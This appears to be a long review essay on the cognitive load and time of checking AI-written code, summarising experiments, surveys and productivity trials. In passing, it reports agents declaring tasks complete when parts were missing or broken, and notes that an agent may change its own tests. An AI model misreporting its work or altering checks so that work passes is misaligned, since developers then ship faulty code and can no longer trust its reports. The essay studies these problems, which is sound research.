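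No one seems to have published a figure for agents comparable to the 22.4%. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) suggests that the share is probably higher, since users put in more than 12 minutes of effort on average, much of it to understand what the agent had done. But the study could not separate checking from writing the next prompt. Agents reduced users' effort in the study, though not necessarily the total time.

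Surveys suggest that checking AI-written code can be hard work without cancelling the savings developers feel from using AI. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers felt that AI had cut their time on five of six development tasks, the exception being reviewing. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of agent users found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half of all respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, yet still said that agents had reduced their workload.

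### Knowing that a model wrote the code

If checking is more useful when people put more effort into it, those who put in more effort should find more bugs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, 2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs that contained faulty code from Copilot. They told half the participants where the code came from. Of the other 14, 11 never realised that a model had written it.

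The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the uninformed group. They also rated their effort higher, at 6.4 compared with 5.6 on the NASA-TLX effort scale, and their eyes rested on the screen for longer. The differences in bugs fixed and effort ratings only just reach statistical significance. Taken at face value, they mean that better checking took more effort. Even the informed group, who knew to be suspicious, left about two in five bugs unfixed in the 20 minutes they had for each program.

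These participants had a harder job than someone checking their own assistant's code, because they had not written the prompts. They looked back and forth between the code and the comments that had served as prompts, apparently to find where the two disagreed. Some gave up on long faulty passages and rewrote them. One said that after spending so long on the details, next time he might "just delete the entire code and write it myself". Another saw an advantage in unfamiliar code, saying that he would "fall into the same traps" when debugging his own.

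A 2026 follow-up, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al.), tested the effect of an AI label separately from the effect of the code itself. In the study, 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before Copilot and ChatGPT came out, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and added a made-up prompt. Participants looked longer at a passage when it carried the label. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage but made almost no difference on very short passages.

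Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes jumped just as far as they did on the unlabelled code, which suggests they scanned both in the same way. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful. The code was identical with and without the label, so suspicion alone accounts for the added time. A better model would not remove that added time until people came to trust its code, and the experiment can't show whether such code is easier to check.

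### The limits of attention

Programmers were studying how much code a person can review long before language models. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces formal review to a 1976 paper by Fagan, an IBM engineer, who proposed inspecting code in planned stages. A common rule from that tradition limits a review to two hours. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) repeats this rule and calls one hour ideal, but gives no data. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) derives a reading speed from the rule. A module typically has 200 to 400 lines, so reviewers must cover 100 to 200 lines an hour to finish in two hours. This speed is calculated from the time limit and module length, without measuring how fast anyone reads.

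The same work summarises two sets of measurements. Basili and Perricone found that inspectors caught 1.6 errors per hundred lines when reading 50 lines an hour, and 0.6 when reading 200. Russell's 1991 figures cover higher speeds. The last column of this table is the product of his first two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
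| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Fast reviewers found far fewer of the errors in a given piece of code than slow reviewers did, but about as many per hour. By these figures, finding an error takes roughly ten minutes of inspection at any speed, and reading faster mainly means missing more errors. Speed may not have caused the difference, because inspectors may have slowed down where the code was bad. At 150 lines an hour, Russell's inspectors found three times as many errors per line as Basili and Perricone's, so the code and the people matter too.

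Modern limits on the size of a change are also conventions. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), Google's guidelines call 100 lines reasonable and 1,000 usually too many, and the maintainers of stable Linux releases accept at most 100. It also cites research by Baum and colleagues that found reviewers are more effective on smaller changes.

Reviewers' attention should fade in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code, because fading depends on the reader. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) attributes it to cognitive load, because reviewers have to build a mental model of the program and reason about bugs spread over several files, which often exceeds working memory. The rates at which people find errors are less likely to carry over to AI-written code, because they depend on which errors the code contains. Tang's participants thought that Copilot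 was strong on syntax and weak on logic. Reviewers of human code also tend to miss deep logic errors, according to a study of reviews at Microsoft cited in *The End of Code Review*. Current models make fewer mistakes than Copilot did then, so a reviewer will read more lines for each mistake she finds.

The bigger difference is the volume of code to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) quotes a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. At 150 lines an hour, 10,000 lines would take about 67 hours to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up.

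### Automation bias

People who can't read everything have to decide what to trust, and that decision can be distorted by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with less scrutiny than it deserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If programmers behave in the same way, they will check code less when checking takes more effort, and they will feel that they have saved effort.

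There is little evidence from programming itself. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (January 2026) noted that nobody had systematically studied cognitive biases in real-world programming with language models. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Burelli and colleagues cite a finding by Welter and colleagues that developers scrutinised an AI's suggestions less than a human partner's.

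In the survey of 116 people, 99% said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Almost any programmer has probably done the same with code from a forum or a colleague, so the figure alone does not show a bias towards AI code. People who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of -0.53). This fits the idea that careful reading helps catch bugs, although people rated both their own care and their own bugs.

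In Tang's study, participants who knew that a model had written the code found more of the bugs. This appears to be evidence against automation bias, but the researchers had asked everyone to look for faults. Automation bias is more of a danger when nothing prompts the programmer to look, for example when a program runs and the row count is right. It may also grow with use. One developer in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* recalled having done "a lot more fact checking" six months earlier, though another said that the time spent asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure had gone up.

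### Making checking cheaper

Some tools do part of the checking for almost no effort. A type checker rejects code that uses the wrong kind of value, such as an attempt to multiply a date by a name. But it would not have caught the mistake with "Harris, Jones Ltd", because customer names and addresses are both text. Asking for smaller pieces of code also helps. Just over half of the respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey found large changes or changes to several files difficult to review. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports that people who split up their tasks were less inclined to accept an answer because it sounded confident.

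Another approach makes it easier to see what the code does. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built a Python editor that shows the values of variables beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes. Seventeen people, mostly students, judged five AI suggestions for each of two problems. Eight had the live display, and nine had to run the code and print the values themselves.

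One problem was to compute statistics from a pandas table about dogs. People with the live display of values reported less mental demand, effort and frustration on this problem, and spent 14% of their time looking at the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for the other group. The two groups reported similar load on the other problem, which was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and settle ties alphabetically. All five suggestions for that problem were wrong. The display shows that something is wrong, but the programmer still has to know how to fix it. Ferdowsi and colleagues think that fixing the code took more effort than checking it.

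Three people without the display unknowingly submitted code that broke ties incorrectly. One of them had relied on a comment that described an alphabetical tie-break the code did not perform. Nobody with the display misjudged a suggestion, though with so few people the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants treated the dog table as a one-time job and looked at the results, but they read the letter-pair code more closely because it had to work for any string.

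Researchers at Aalborg University tried to make students more careful by making AI code slower to accept. They gave ordinary Copilot to half of 38 master's students in software engineering. The other half used a version that highlighted code they had pasted from the AI, commented on their code line by line and made them type out each suggestion. After 25 minutes of Python tasks, the groups did not differ significantly in intrinsic, extraneous or germane load, confidence, frustration or the number of tasks completed.

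Most students overlooked or ignored the highlighting and the comments. Many found the typing frustrating, though some saw its value for learning. The researchers recorded whether the programs compiled but not whether students caught more mistakes, so they could have missed extra care. Still, retyping a line doesn't reveal whether it is right. The live display is a more plausible way to reduce the effort of checking code because it gave people new information about it.

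### When a test replaces reading

A test can replace reading the code if the right answers come from an independent source and the test covers the cases that matter. For example, if the firm has a list of its customers, the programmer can compare every name in the repaired table with that list in a line or two of code. "Harris" is not on the list, so the test exposes the misplaced comma even if she never reads the function. The test will also work on next month's file.

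If she asks the assistant for tests, she may just have to read those instead of the function. If the function handles a stray comma only in the address, the tests will probably put the comma there too, and the function will pass them all. She then has to judge whether the expected answers are right, as Crawshaw had to when his model made them up, and notice that no row has a comma in the customer's name. Ten rows with their expected results are easier to read than the function, so this may still save effort. But a missing case is hard to notice, and if she thinks of it, she has already found the bug without the tests.

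*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* compares agents with compilers, whose output programmers once checked by hand. As that became impractical, engineers turned to standard test suites, mathematical proofs of correctness and automatic comparison of different compilers. The paper also points out that, unlike a compiler, which translates a precise program, an agent has to guess what a loose request means and may change its own tests. A programmer who relies on tests therefore has to write down what she wants precisely enough to test it, and check that the code passed the tests she approved. For a program with no specification, that could take as long as reading the code.

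### When checking costs less than writing

The inspection figures give a rough idea of how much code a programmer can check before the assistant stops saving her time. In the 30-minute example for Lefkowitz's formula, the assistant saved time only if checking took less than 13 minutes, or less than 7 minutes if she could have found and adapted an example in 20 minutes. At 150 lines an hour, she could check about 32 lines in 13 minutes and about 17 in 7 minutes. At 450 lines an hour she could read three times as much, but Russell's inspectors found fewer than half as many errors per line at that speed. One person reading a simple function may go faster than a formal inspection. Even so, if the assistant returns a hundred lines for a half-hour task, reading them all carefully will probably take at least as much time as the assistant saved.

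Checking AI-written code is likely to take a programmer less effort than writing it when the answer is short, when she knows the library well enough to recognise that the code is right, or when she can judge the result without studying the code. She can often judge a chart or a one-off table this way, as well as code whose output has to match an older program or a set of known answers. She would have to run and test her own code too, so those steps make little difference to the comparison. The extra effort comes from understanding code that she didn't think through herself.

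Grinberg's estimate is more plausible when faults in the code have no visible effect (a security hole, for example), when the programmer isn't yet sure what she wants, or when she will have to change the code later and needs to understand all of it. If the code is bad enough that she has to rewrite it, she does the work of both checking and writing.

Developers seem to consider the effort of checking when they decide whether to use an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% said they work without one when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Surveys of satisfied users therefore leave out many of the tasks that would have taken the most effort to check. Developers can easily misjudge this effort in advance, and they can't safely rely on the agent's own report, since 41% of the respondents often had agents call a task complete when parts were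 missing or broken.

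## Felt effort and measured load

Most evidence on load so far comes from people's own ratings. Two experiments from 2026 used instruments to record load while students worked with Java code. Load was higher with AI in one and lower in the other.

### Reading code with a chat window

White and colleagues recruited students from two Java-based courses at Colorado State University. Twenty-two finished the experiment, but technical problems disrupted one session and one student never consulted the AI, so the analysis covers 20. Each student read six pieces of Java, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one piece of each length they could ask Google's Gemini anything they liked, in a browser window on a second monitor, and for the other they had only the code.

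Students had up to four, five or six minutes to read the code, depending on its length. They then answered four multiple-choice questions without AI, under a tight time limit and with the code still on the screen. The questions covered what the code was for, what it would do when it ran, how its parts fitted together and how to change it. Afterwards the students rated their workload.

During the reading and the quiz, students did the detection-response task, pressing a button at each vibration. They responded 11.2% more slowly in the AI condition. If a response normally took half a second, this would add about a twentieth of a second. The slowdown was 12.7% while they read and 6.9% during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. They also responded to slightly fewer vibrations, 93% in the AI condition and 97% without AI.

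The slowdown appeared for short, medium and long code (8.9%, 15.2% and 9.5%). It was largest for medium code because students responded unusually quickly when they read it alone. Students with more Java experience slowed down about as much as the others.

The extra load did not lead to better answers. The average quiz score was 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it. Students got full marks on 50% of the pieces they read with Gemini and 58% of those they read alone. With so many scores near the maximum, the quiz could hardly have detected a benefit from AI, as White and colleagues acknowledge.

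The researchers attribute the slowdown to students doing two things at once. Students who read alone only have to understand the code. With Gemini, they also have to write prompts, read explanations, look back and forth between two monitors and compare the explanations with the code. Some students described this, and one fully trusted Gemini only when its answer matched their own reading.

Most students used Gemini for an overview and then read the code in larger chunks. Some consulted it only to confirm what they had already worked out. About a quarter relied on the explanations instead of the code, and one of them "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". This didn't always save effort. One student complained that the AI's wordy text took longer to get through and that they missed vital information.

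It is less obvious why responses were still slower during the quiz. White and colleagues think that students who had relied on Gemini understood the code less well and had to work harder without the tool. Students who had skipped the code may also have read it for the first time during the quiz, or they may have been more tired after a more demanding few minutes. Separate response times for the different ways of using Gemini would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers do not report them.

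The experiment provides little evidence on whether checking AI-written code takes as much effort as adapting code from the web, because the researchers supplied the code and nobody searched for, wrote or adapted any. Students in the control condition read it unaided. The closest everyday equivalent is a programmer asking a chatbot to explain a function she already has, from an assistant or a forum. The explanation probably adds to her load unless she couldn't have followed the function alone, in which case it may save her more effort than it takes to read. The short pieces of code in the experiment were too easy to test that second case.

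The researchers' statistical model also allows for some students responding faster than others, but it assumes that AI slowed all of them by the same proportion. With only 20 students, this assumption makes the result look more certain than it is. The slowdown is still credible because it appeared for all three lengths of code and because students missed more signals when they used AI.

### What the ratings missed

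The students' NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.18), nor did their answers to a single question about how easy the task was (p = 0.16). White and colleagues conclude that people do not notice how much mental effort they spend on AI tools. They suggest that chat assistants feel smooth to use, and that this hides the work of writing prompts, judging the answers and switching attention.

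The title *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* goes a little beyond the ratings. Any difference in how hard the work felt was too small or too inconsistent to detect, so the ratings do not show that it felt easier with AI. The design also made a difference hard to detect. Students gave their ratings after a quiz that they took without AI in both conditions, so they were probably judging the reading and the quiz together. Each student also gave only six sets of ratings, compared with about 400 button responses. Students could have felt slightly more strain with AI without the questionnaire detecting it.

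Workload ratings and instrument measurements disagreed long before AI assistants existed. White and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Yeh and Wickens on why people's workload ratings can differ from their performance. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, ratings were lower with ChatGPT but the sensors showed no clear difference. In Tang's experiment, the ratings and eye tracking agreed.

A programmer's impression that AI makes work easier is weak evidence that it lowers cognitive load, just as her impression that she works faster is weak evidence that she saves time. Instruments alone can't show whether load has fallen either, because each one responds to only some kinds of effort.

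### Writing code while wearing sensors

Burelli and colleagues tested 60 students, 34 at the University of Bari and 26 at the IT University of Copenhagen. About four in five used AI tools every day. Each student had 20 minutes to write each of two Java programs, one with ChatGPT (4o-mini) and one without. One program decided how a phone should connect to the internet, and the other handled a shopping cart. The researchers gave the instructions mostly as diagrams to keep students from simply pasting them into ChatGPT.

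Students working without ChatGPT seem to have had no way to look things up. A static web page, such as the Google homepage, replaced the chat window next to their code editor, and Burelli and colleagues describe no working search. The experiment is therefore best treated as a comparison between ChatGPT and unaided programming.

The researchers compared ten signals from the brain, eyes, heart and skin, though they could record the heart and skin signals only in Bari. Only two of the ten differed significantly between the conditions. These were the ratio of theta to alpha brain rhythms, which tends to rise with mental effort, and the blink rate, which tends to fall when people read demanding material on a screen. The table shows how much higher or lower each was with ChatGPT. The two rows use different units, so figures can be compared only within a row.

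| Signal | Difference with ChatGPT, first task | Difference with ChatGPT, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Theta-to-alpha ratio | 1.16 lower (significant) | 0.15 higher (not significant) |
| Blink rate | 0.09 higher (not significant) | 1.76 higher (significant) |

Both significant differences suggest lower load with ChatGPT, but neither signal differed significantly on both tasks. Each student worked in both conditions but did each task in only one, so the figures for a single task compare two different groups of students.

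Burelli and colleagues also report that the theta-to-alpha ratio was lower with ChatGPT overall, by 1.11. That looks like a further result, but it is the first-task difference again. Their overall model treats the first task as the baseline, so the figure of 1.11 applies to that task. The model then adjusts the difference upwards by 1.27 for the second task, which gives

*-1.11 + 1.27 = +0.16*

This is almost exactly the difference they found for the second task alone. Averaged over both tasks, the ratio was about 0.5 lower with ChatGPT, less than half the reported figure.

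Blink rate wasn't in the plan the researchers published before collecting data. They added it later and dropped some of the planned eye-tracking measures. Students may also have blinked more with ChatGPT for reasons other than lower load, such as pausing while they waited for an answer.

The differences were also small. ChatGPT use, task order and their interaction together explained about 2% of the variation in the theta-to-alpha ratio, while differences between students explained far more. The statistical significance is probably overstated too. The researchers calculated each signal over one-minute windows that started every 12 seconds, so each window shared 48 seconds of data with the next. Their model accounts for differences between students but not for this overlap.

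All the students used the full 20 minutes, but none finished a program that compiled and passed the researchers' tests, so the researchers graded how much of each program was correct. Because the students never had a working program, they probably did little of the final checking that the equal-effort claim is about.

The students also filled in NASA-TLX after each task, but Burelli and colleagues do not report whether they felt less effort with ChatGPT. They tested instead whether the ratings matched performance. Students who rated their own performance highly had usually done better, and students who reported more effort had usually done worse. Neither relationship was significantly weaker with ChatGPT. This suggests that the students could judge roughly how well they had done, but it does not establish whether they could judge how hard they had worked.

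### Why the experiments point opposite ways

The clearest reason for the disagreement is what the AI could take over. In Colorado, the students had to understand the code well enough to answer questions about it without help, and Gemini couldn't do that for them. In Bari and Copenhagen, they had to produce code, and ChatGPT could produce some of it. In the terms used earlier for comparing search with AI, the work in the reading experiment was

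*alone = read*

*with Gemini = read + prompt + wait + read the explanation + compare*

and in the writing experiment it was roughly

*alone = plan + write + run*

*with ChatGPT = prompt + wait + read + check + repair*

Gemini added steps without changing the task, so it could lower cognitive load only by making the reading easier. ChatGPT replaced the writing and some of the planning with other steps, so it could raise or lower the load.

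Most programmers who use an assistant are in the second situation when they ask for code and in the first when they have to vouch for it. The programmer with the broken CSV file doesn't have to write the joining function. If she then asks the assistant to explain the function and also reads it herself, she is doing what the Colorado students did. The experiments are therefore compatible and may describe different parts of the same session.

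*AI-Assisted Software Development 2026*, from the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a planned experiment on developers' brain activity and proposes a similar division. It hypothesizes that writing prompts is mentally more like writing code, and that working with the AI's output is more like reading code. If so, the load of an AI-assisted session depends partly on how the developer divides their time between the two.

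The instruments may also partly explain the disagreement. The button should be sensitive to divided attention, including glancing between two monitors. The theta-to-alpha ratio over a 20-minute task includes the quiet periods while ChatGPT generates an answer. A student who skims ChatGPT's code while glancing between it and the diagrams might respond late to the button and still have a low ratio. Measuring the same people with both instruments would show how often this happens.

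Experience doesn't seem to explain the difference. Burelli and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT affected undergraduates and graduate students differently, and Java experience made no clear difference in the Colorado study. But all the participants were students. Developers who have worked with a language for ten years may read its code with much less effort and so gain less from explanations. Al Haque and colleagues planned to study expertise in their experiment, as well as how developers' sense of their own productivity relates to their load.

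Neither experiment had a search condition. Burelli and colleagues cite an EEG experiment that did, in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people writing essays. Connections between brain regions were weaker in people who used a language model than in those who used a search engine, and strongest in people who used no tool. This suggests that AI requires less mental work than search, at least for essays. Unlike an essay, a program has to run, and a programmer who can't get it to run has to start thinking again.

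### Relief or disengagement

A programmer's theta-to-alpha ratio would probably be lower if the assistant spared her a search through the documentation, and also if she stopped thinking about whether the code was right. Burelli and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They call the pattern reduced cognitive engagement and recommend that assistants prompt developers to review code critically. But a lower ratio doesn't show that students reviewed the code less carefully than they should have.

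One way to tell relief from disengagement is to check whether people under less load also did worse work. Halfway through the task, students who blinked more while using ChatGPT tended to write worse programs, while those who blinked more working alone tended to write better ones. If more blinking means less load, low load may be a sign that a student working alone found the task easy, but that a student using ChatGPT had disengaged.

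The evidence for this reversal is weak, however. The researchers tested about thirty combinations of signal and task stage, and the other eye and brain signals didn't show such a clear reversal. They also reduced each program's score to "high" or "low". The result is best treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment to test.

Confidence in the tool may also affect how much load people report. Burelli and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which people with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported putting in more. Two programmers could therefore use the same assistant on the same function and report different loads because only one checked its output.

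A larger study suggests that both relief and disengagement occur. Shan, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind and the Machine*, analysed 27 weeks of data from a global IT organisation and ran a randomised experiment with 253 software developers. The field study used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period to remove influences that affected both equally. AI affected the quantity and quality of developers' code, but the effects depended heavily on how they used it. Less mental effort could accompany worse code, but in other uses developers wrote better code with less effort.

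Shan and colleagues explain this through cognitive load theory. When developers used AI to come up with ideas and to debug, it removed extraneous load but left the productive thinking to them. Someone loading the CSV file might ask for three ways of handling the bad rows, then choose one herself. She doesn't have to read through forum threads, but she still has to decide what the file means. If she asks for a finished function and accepts it, her load falls because she has left that decision to the assistant too, which may cause her problems later.

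The result is some evidence against the equal-effort claim, because developers who merely checked less would be unlikely to produce better code. It doesn't refute the claim, because code can be better without its author being more confident in it. *Mind and the Machine* also doesn't show how AI compares with a web search for the same ideas. A 2025 conference paper that appears to cover the same 27 weeks, *How Does Generative AI Usage Affect the Coding Performance of Developers?*, found that developers with AI tools completed more user stories per week. User stories are short descriptions of what users need the software to do, so the number completed measures output, which can rise whether or not effort falls.

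Higher load is no easier to interpret than lower load, because the Colorado students' slower responses could also reflect engagement. White and colleagues favor the explanation that the students were doing two tasks at once, but their quiz couldn't show whether the extra effort helped the students learn.

### Three answers from the same developers

Professional developers at the software company SAP gave answers about effort that seem to contradict each other. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) followed 21 developers at two California sites for four days in spring 2025. On a paper form, the developers recorded each task, its start and end times, whether they had used generative AI, and their cognitive load on a scale from 1 to 7. They also wore wristbands that measured their heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature.

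The developers rated the load of tasks done with AI about one point higher than that of tasks done without it, after adjustment for differences between developers, task length and task type. Ratings also rose by 0.007 points per minute of task length, so using AI was associated with about as much extra load as making a task 140 minutes longer. The developers rated development work 1.4 points more demanding than miscellaneous activities, and 0.6 points more demanding than meetings and other collaboration.

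The wristband data could not show whether the developers' ratings were accurate. Of eleven signals, only variation in skin temperature improved predictions of a developer's rating after accounting for task type, task length and AI use. Skin temperature varied less during tasks with higher ratings, but this explained only about 1.4% of the variation in ratings. Movement, mood and room temperature also affect these signals, which makes small differences in load hard to detect in an ordinary office.

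Yet when the researchers asked the same developers about AI in general, they tended to agree that working with it took less mental effort than working without it. In controlled sessions with set tasks, they had also felt less workload with GitHub Copilot than without it. However, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* reports that this benefit shrank for heavy users and for those who combined code suggestions with chat. Heavy use might have made the work harder, or developers might have turned to Copilot more often when a task was already going badly.

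The same ambiguity affects the higher ratings in everyday work. Developers chose when to use AI, and may well have used it for their hardest tasks. Controlling for task type only partly addresses this, because "development-heavy" covers both renaming a variable and tracing a fault across several services. The researchers had also encouraged developers to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, so some may have used it where they normally wouldn't. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe the result as an association and say it doesn't mean AI generally makes development harder.

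Another explanation they offer is that a general opinion and a rating of one task draw on different memories. Someone asked about AI in general may think of the boilerplate it wrote yesterday and forget the half hour spent correcting its mistakes. That would make the general opinion less reliable than the task rating. They also cite a long-term survey by Vella and Blincoe in which respondents thought AI was good for their cognitive load, but said they now wrote less code themselves and put more effort into directing, reviewing and correcting the AI.

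The developers could also have been right each time, because a rating describes how demanding a task was, not how much work AI saved. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes at a load of 4 without AI and 40 minutes at a load of 5 with it. Multiplying minutes by load gives a crude estimate of total effort, 240 without AI and 200 with it. The developer would rate the task as more demanding with AI and still be right that AI had saved her effort. If the task took 50 minutes with AI, the total would be 250, and she would be wrong. Each task appears in the SAP logs only once, either with AI or without it, so the logs can't be used to tell which happened.

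## Speed, output and the work passed to reviewers

Few researchers have measured cognitive load, but many have timed developers or counted the code they produce. Those studies help show whether AI reduces effort only if it is clear whose time they include and what developers did with any time AI saved.

### Slower work that felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from large projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none,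 and they mostly used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Developers working without AI could still use search engines, so the trial comes closer to comparing AI with search-and-adapt than most studies of professionals do. It also comes closer than most to holding the standard of work constant. The projects had strict reviewers, three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear difference in quality between the two conditions.

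However, these developers had little to search for, because they knew their projects well. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on tasks for which they expected to need little documentation or searching. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work, estimated that his task would have taken three more hours without AI. The evidence on familiarity, which Becker and colleagues call moderate, suggests that the slowdown applies least to tasks that a programmer would otherwise solve by searching for code and adapting it.

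Becker and colleagues also labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for the model, and some time prompting it. They also spent somewhat more of their time with nothing happening on the screen. They may have been resting or thinking hard then, so the recordings can't show whether the longer tasks were also more tiring.

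The developers disagreed about effort. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems", and a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues consider whether developers accepted slower work because it was easier, but they class the evidence as unclear. If AI did make the work easier, that might also explain why the developers misjudged their speed, since easier work may seem to go faster.

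Multiplying minutes by average load, as with the SAP developers, shows how much easier the work would have to be to offset extra time. A 100-minute task at a load of 5 comes to 500. If the task takes 119 minutes with AI, the total is lower only if the average load falls below 4.2. That drop is possible, but nobody measured the load.

### Older experiments

In 2022, Vaithilingam and colleagues found that programmers were no faster with an early code-generation tool, but most preferred it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, similarly summarise the early research on code completion as finding modest or no measurable effects but favourable opinions.

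Peng and colleagues (2023) found one of the largest gains, with developers using GitHub Copilot writing a very basic JavaScript web server 56% faster than those without it. Becker and colleagues object that few programming jobs resemble this one, and that Copilot's model was probably trained on a lot of similar code. The developers could also see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. These tests did much of the checking, whereas METR's developers had to satisfy experienced colleagues.

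### Developers who won't work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

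METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The main problem is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks and people that AI probably speeds up most, so the true time saving is likely larger than the estimates.

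In a reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were still willing to submit these tasks, and the gain could easily be larger on the ones they held back.

The refusals may also be evidence about effort. METR paid by the hour, so working more slowly without AI would not have lowered a developer's hourly pay. One developer said "my head's going to explode" if he did too much the old way, which he compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That sounds like a complaint about effort as well as time. But the developers were working on their own projects, so they may just have wanted to get more done.

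Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If a developer produces more tests with AI in the same time, her completion time is no shorter, but she may have good reason to be more confident in her code.

### Faster at tasks that nobody needed

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

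METR had expected answers about speed to be higher, because people use AI for tasks that it makes much faster but that matter little. Its example is a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard for her data. Suppose the dashboard takes her one hour with AI and would have taken ten without it. She has worked ten times as fast, but if she would never have built it without AI, she has done an extra hour of work and saved no effort.

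The reported gains may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Employers receive most of the value of faster work, so a wish for easier work could explain part of that figure. METR regards the figure as weak evidence because the answers varied so widely.

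### Twice as many changes in the same working day

Companies usually see how much developers produce, but not how long each task takes. A common measure of output is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before someone merges them into a shared program.

A study by He and colleagues used records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output by a factor of about 1.5. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase also came from AI, because it reached everyone at the same time.

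The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers undo a change only if they notice a problem, and the researchers had no data on faults that reached customers or on how easy the code was to maintain.

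The developers' days did not necessarily become easier. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. If each change took half as much effort as before, their total effort stayed the same, because they made twice as many changes. A developer could therefore truthfully report both that AI had made the work easier and that she was just as tired at the end of the day.

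*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing adopters of AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted code completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions issued to users) by only 30%.

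Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which somebody has to review AI output before it is of any use. At a stage of production that AI partly automates, the model gives

*useful output = the smaller of (AI output) and (φ × hours of review)*

where φ is the amount of AI output that a person can review in an hour. If an agent writes 1,000 lines, and a developer can review 150 lines an hour and has two hours, only 300 lines count. A better model raises φ if its code needs less review, whereas a faster one adds nothing once the reviewer is busy all day.

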